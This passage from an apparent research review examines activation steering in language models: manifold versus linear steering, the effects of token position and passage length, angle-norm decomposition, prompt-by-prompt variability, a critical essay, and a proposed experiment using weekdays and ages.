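| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Every token | 3 | 3 |

Steering could be 10 to 16 times as strong at one prompt token as at all of them before it did harm. The total strength across tokens may matter more than the strength at each one, since a strength of 5 at each of 12 prompt tokens adds up to 60. More surprisingly, steering every generated token was no more harmful than steering one prompt token, though the replies had at most 32 tokens, which left little time for the effect to build up.

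*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares steering every token with steering selected tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, using a direction meant to reduce toxicity. Steering every token raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, from 23.0 to 48.6. A setting of 0.2, where 1 means every token, raised it only to 27.2. Selecting tokens hardly improved instruction following as judged by GPT-5-mini, which preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones about 38% to 40% of the time under both methods. Less steering would be expected to damage fluency less anyway, so the comparison is useful only alongside a measure of how much toxicity each setting removes.

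In manifold steering, a change at layer 28 can directly affect later tokens only through the last few layers. It affects the rest of the text mainly through the word the model writes. If steering makes the model answer "Friday", that word can influence every layer at every later token, just as it would if the model had produced it without steering.

Holding the activation at the Friday point for every generated token would probably produce "Friday Friday Friday" rather than a passage set on a Friday, because the curve at layer 28 represents the day the model is about to name. Steering a passage requires a curve that represents a lasting state, such as the day a story takes place. That curve may well lie in another layer.

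### From one word to a passage

Language models write one token at a time, so in principle control over every next-token distribution is control over the text. For a prompt *x* and a reply $y_1, \ldots, y_m$,

$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_m \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1}).$$

Wurgaft and colleagues measured the first factor. The others depend on the words already written and on any further steering, so a smooth change in the first factor doesn't guarantee a smooth change in the product. For example, a model steered to the midpoint between two days might give each day a probability of one half. Each finished reply would name only one of them, so the mixture would appear only across replies.

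The researchers leave longer outputs to future work, but they suggest treating the steered quantity in those cases as a belief, a hidden variable that influences many words. Steering along a sycophancy curve, if one exists, would then change how much or in what way a whole reply flatters the user. They add that complex concepts may need "a notion of dynamics over manifolds", but they don't develop the idea. This may mean that the steering target should move as the text progresses. For example, a story with a sad middle and a happy ending moves through different emotions, so steering every sentence toward the same one would spoil it.

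The worry is justified for linear steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) took directions that worked on multiple-choice questions and applied them to open-ended replies. Steering moved the average sycophancy score as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For refusal, negative steering lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also lowered it, to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Some replies from Llama 3.1 had still not ended after 4,096 tokens.

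If steering either way along a direction increases hallucination, the steering is probably damaging the text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that a judge can mistake steered nonsense for the intended behaviour, for example hallucination, and scores steered text on a second axis to guard against this. Next-token probabilities can't reveal such damage if it begins several words later.

The same paper points out that an open-ended reply has no single well-defined token from which to build a steering vector. The choice of token is obvious for weekday questions, but for sycophancy a researcher could use the last token of the reply, an average over the reply or the last token of the prompt, and each might give a different curve. The objection about passages therefore raises the objection about positions again.

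Curveball steering comes closest to answering the objection, because Raval and colleagues applied curved steps to every generated token and scored whole replies. Its results on open-ended traits were mixed, which gives no reason to expect that an advantage on single words will carry over to whole replies. But Curveball steering doesn't follow a curve through ordered concept values, so it doesn't directly test the splines that Wurgaft and colleagues used.

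Steering may visibly change a passage's wording but leave the passage as a whole much the same. *MetaSteer* (2026) plotted the paths of steered replies and found that their overall shape stayed comparatively stable at the level of sentences, while wording, tone and formatting changed. Each path had only six points, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is still a reason to score a passage's content as well as its vocabulary.

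### The same push at unequal tokens

A direction may be right at every token and still have uneven effects. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate two things that linear steering changes together, the activation's length and its angle to the concept direction. Their concept score *c* is the cosine of that angle. To bring an activation of length *r* from score *c* to a target score γ, one has to add the concept direction with strength

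$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right).$$

For a target of 0.5, three tokens might need quite different pushes.

| Length | Score before | Push needed | Score after a fixed push of 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.8 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0 | 11.5 | 0.28 |

Aparin and Gaintseva tested both approaches on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took each concept direction from the last prompt token and applied it at every token during generation, at a layer three quarters of the way through the model. The concepts were truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment.

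The angle of the activations carried almost all the concept information that linear probes could detect. On one sentiment dataset, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 92.5% accurate with the full activations, 92.4% after scaling them to length one and 53.4% with the length alone. But length affected how much steering disrupted the model. Setting every token to a score of 0.7 while keeping the activations' original lengths raised perplexity sharply. Making the steered activations 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the concept scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

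This is good evidence that a direction from one token can be useful at others, including in replies of 128 tokens. It doesn't show that the direction is the best one there, because the researchers never fitted new directions at the generated tokens. A uniform score may not be desirable either. In a gloomy review, "dreadful" presumably scores higher than "the", and forcing both to the same value may be part of why strong steering is so disruptive. Steering toward scores that vary from token to token, as they do in natural text, would test this.

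The study also shows that activation lengths at one token can be a poor guide to lengths at others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of activation length was 8% of the mean at the last prompt token and 12.5% over generated tokens, but 140% over all prompt tokens, largely because the first tokens are unusual. In the base model, it was 90% even over generated tokens. A curve of fixed size would fit many of these activations badly.

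Differences in activation length may also explain part of the advantage that Wurgaft and colleagues found for manifold steering. A straight path across a circle changes an activation's distance from the centre as well as its angle. Researchers could separate the effects of length and angle by comparing the curve with a straight path whose activations are rescaled to match the lengths of those on the curve.

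### Why prompts respond differently

Results that are averages over prompts can hide failures on individual ones. Gao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. For each prompt, they imagine an axis that runs from the current activation to one that would express the target concept fluently. A general steering vector *v* never follows this axis exactly, so they write it as

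$$v = v_{\text{axis}} + v_{\perp} + \epsilon,$$

where $v_{\perp}$ lies in a plane at right angles to the axis and ε has little effect. In some sectors of the plane, the sideways part helps the target concept. In others it favours competing concepts and delays or suppresses the target. The axis and the plane around it give the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis its name.

Two of its predictions held for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-Chat 7B. Shrinking the sideways part of the vector delayed both the appearance of the target concept and the breakdown of the text, so this part contributes to both success and damage. The other prediction was that two prompts with similar axes need not respond alike. Across pairs of prompts, the similarity of the axes had a correlation of −0.034 with the difference in the strength at which the concept first appeared.

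They conclude that the helpful sectors are inherently unpredictable, but their proof supports only the narrower claim that the axis and the steering vector alone don't determine the outcome. If there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. The rest of the activation might still determine the outcome. The strength at which a concept first appears in a reply of at most 32 tokens is also a rough measure, and noise in it would push the correlation towards zero.

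Because of this hypothesis, manifold steering results should include the spread across prompts as well as the average. Variation should be small in the weekday task, where steering overwrites everything that distinguishes the prompts at the last token. In ordinary text, the same overwriting would remove information about the rest of the story, which the activation also has to carry. Gao and colleagues compared prompts, not token positions, but their explanation could also apply across positions, because the mixture of concepts changes along a text.

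### A trace or an account of the computation?

*Single Token Geometry 04*, an essay published on the Deep Manifold blog in May 2026, criticises manifold steering on theoretical grounds. Despite the series title, it doesn't compare token positions, and it reports no experiment. It calls the work important and accepts that geometry matters and that activations and outputs are linked, but it disputes what the fitted curves are.

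One criticism is that "manifold" is too weakly defined. When the essay's author asked Goodfire for a definition on social media, the reply was that manifolds are surfaces that locally resemble Euclidean space. As the essay notes, this doesn't explain what generates the shape or why moving along it should be meaningful. The paper is more precise, because it specifies its spline fully enough for others to rebuild it. But one can draw a smooth spline through any seven points, so the spline alone doesn't show that the model uses the stretch between Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers can test that by leaving out values and by looking for natural activations between the centroids.

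The essay also objects that nobody has explained the isometry, the match between distances along the two curves. This is fair, as Wurgaft and colleagues say that they did not study its origins. They suggest that the structure of a concept shapes both activations and outputs. They argue that statistics of the training data can't fully explain the match, because it also appears for word grids that exist only in the prompt. The essay proposes that training finds stable solutions, "fixed points", which preserve relations between inputs as the network transforms them. It doesn't derive how close the match should be or in which layers it should hold. Measuring the match in layers well before layer 28 would help here.

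Two further claims in the essay could be tested experimentally. The first is that Hellinger distance is a convenient choice that doesn't follow from the network, so one could repeat the analysis with other distances between probability distributions. The second is that a model whose isometry breaks will learn unstably and lose earlier abilities. One could fine-tune a model and check whether the isometry deteriorates before those abilities do.

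The essay's most useful criticism is that a curve is incomplete without the "boundary conditions" of the computation that produces an activation, which include the prompt, attention and the learned weights. Existing results support a modest version of this. Wurgaft and colleagues themselves found a different circle of weekdays for each range of spans in Llama-3.1-70B. Fitting a curve under one set of conditions and testing it under another would show which conditions matter. Token position is one such condition, although the essay doesn't make that connection.

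The claim that the curves are traces of a computation, and that this computation is the real manifold, is harder to test. The essay takes its terms from the numerical manifold method, an engineering technique that models cracks and other discontinuities with two kinds of overlapping patches. It assigns activations to one kind and outputs to the other. Measurements can't distinguish between the two descriptions unless this assignment predicts something that the fitted curves don't.

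The steering results are a good partial answer to the objection. Changing an activation along the curve changes the model's answer, so the curve is more than a passive record. But showing that an intervention works at one position doesn't explain how the model produced the representation there. For character counts, Gurnee and colleagues identified the attention heads whose outputs add up to the curve and showed how other heads use it. Wurgaft and colleagues did nothing comparable for weekday arithmetic, and they leave steering intermediate quantities in a computation to future work.

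The essay ends with the question of whether anyone should steer a learned manifold at all, since better data and training might shape it more naturally. The underlying view is about how to develop models, so no test of the geometry could refute it.

### An experiment on other tokens and longer texts

A decisive experiment would fit a curve at one token, steer along it at other tokens, and score whole passages against those produced by linear steering. Existing studies have done parts of this. Aparin and Gaintseva applied a direction from the last prompt token to generated tokens and scored the resulting text, but they used no fitted concept curve. Raval and colleagues compared curved with linear steps on longer replies, but did not vary the token used for fitting. Oozeer and colleagues compared several paths between the same centroids, but only at one token and for one word.

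The full version could use short stories that mention a day of the week and then continue for 100 tokens. The researchers would fit a curve in a middle layer at each of three places: the day's own token, the full stop of its sentence and the last token of the prompt. They would then steer with every curve at every place and record the quality of the steered passages in a transfer table like the one for probes. They should steer with each curve in two ways, by replacing activations and by adding differences.

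The experiment should also vary the number of steered tokens. If steering changes only the activation at the last prompt token, the model can still retrieve "Tuesday" from the original activation at the day's own token. The experiment should therefore add one condition that steers every token from the day onwards and another that steers every generated token.

A fair linear baseline would change the same components at the same tokens, with its strength tuned equally carefully. This matters because Oozeer and colleagues report that steering strength differs by a factor of 3.4 to 5.7 between changing the whole activation and changing 64 components. Comparing the methods at Friday's centroid would also be pointless, because both paths end there and anyone who has that centroid can use it directly, without a path.

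The informative targets are values that the researchers left out of the fit, but even these can be too easy. If the weekdays lie evenly on a perfect circle and Wednesday is missing, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Thursday has exactly the right angle and 62% of the right radius. Rescaling that point to the right radius would recover Wednesday exactly, without fitting a curve. A character's age would be a harder test, because the curve for ages bends in more complicated ways and the researchers could leave out a whole decade.

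Judges who don't know which method produced a passage would score whether it fits the intended value throughout, whether it is coherent and whether the rest of the story is preserved. For example, a character meant to be 45 should have a job and children that fit that age, as well as the right number after "aged". The results should include the spread across prompts and a comparison with simply instructing the model to write about a 45-year-old, which would show what steering adds.

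If a curve fitted at the token for the day or age steered better than the rescaled line at the other positions, that would resolve the objections about both positions and passages, at least for that concept. If only curves fitted at the steered token worked, manifold steering would need a new curve for each role a token can play. If new curves steered single words better than lines did but passages no better, the results of Wurgaft and colleagues would be a finding about how models choose their next word.
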